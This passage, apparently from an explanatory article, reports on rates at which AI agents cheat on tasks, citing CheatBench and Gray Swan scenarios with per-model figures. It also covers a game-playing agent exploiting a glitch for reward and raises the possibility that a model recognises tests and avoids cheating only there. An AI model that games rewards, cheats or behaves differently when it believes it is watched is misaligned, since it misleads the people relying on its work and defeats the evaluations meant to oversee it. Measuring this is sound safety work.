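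The glitch did not take hold when the researchers started from a version trained on the first few minutes of human games, in which players reliably make these basic tools. They suggest that this version was already better at making the items properly. An agent that can go on to more valuable items loses reward by using the glitch, so it has a reason to stop that is unrelated to what the designers wanted.

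A low rate could also mean that the model recognized the scenarios as tests and deliberately avoided cheating in them. Such a model could still cheat elsewhere. The published rates can't rule this out, because a model that rarely cheats anywhere could have the same low rate.

Rates also vary with the test. IT Brew reports that on CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek models reached 75%, and Grok 78%. Anthropic's model had a much lower rate than Grok and Gemini on both tests, which suggests a real difference between the models, but Opus 5.5's rate on CheatBench was more than twice its rate in Gray Swan's scenarios.

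Even the lowest rate could still mean frequent cheating in ordinary use. Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheats at 0.8% of opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, even if it never searches for the highest score.
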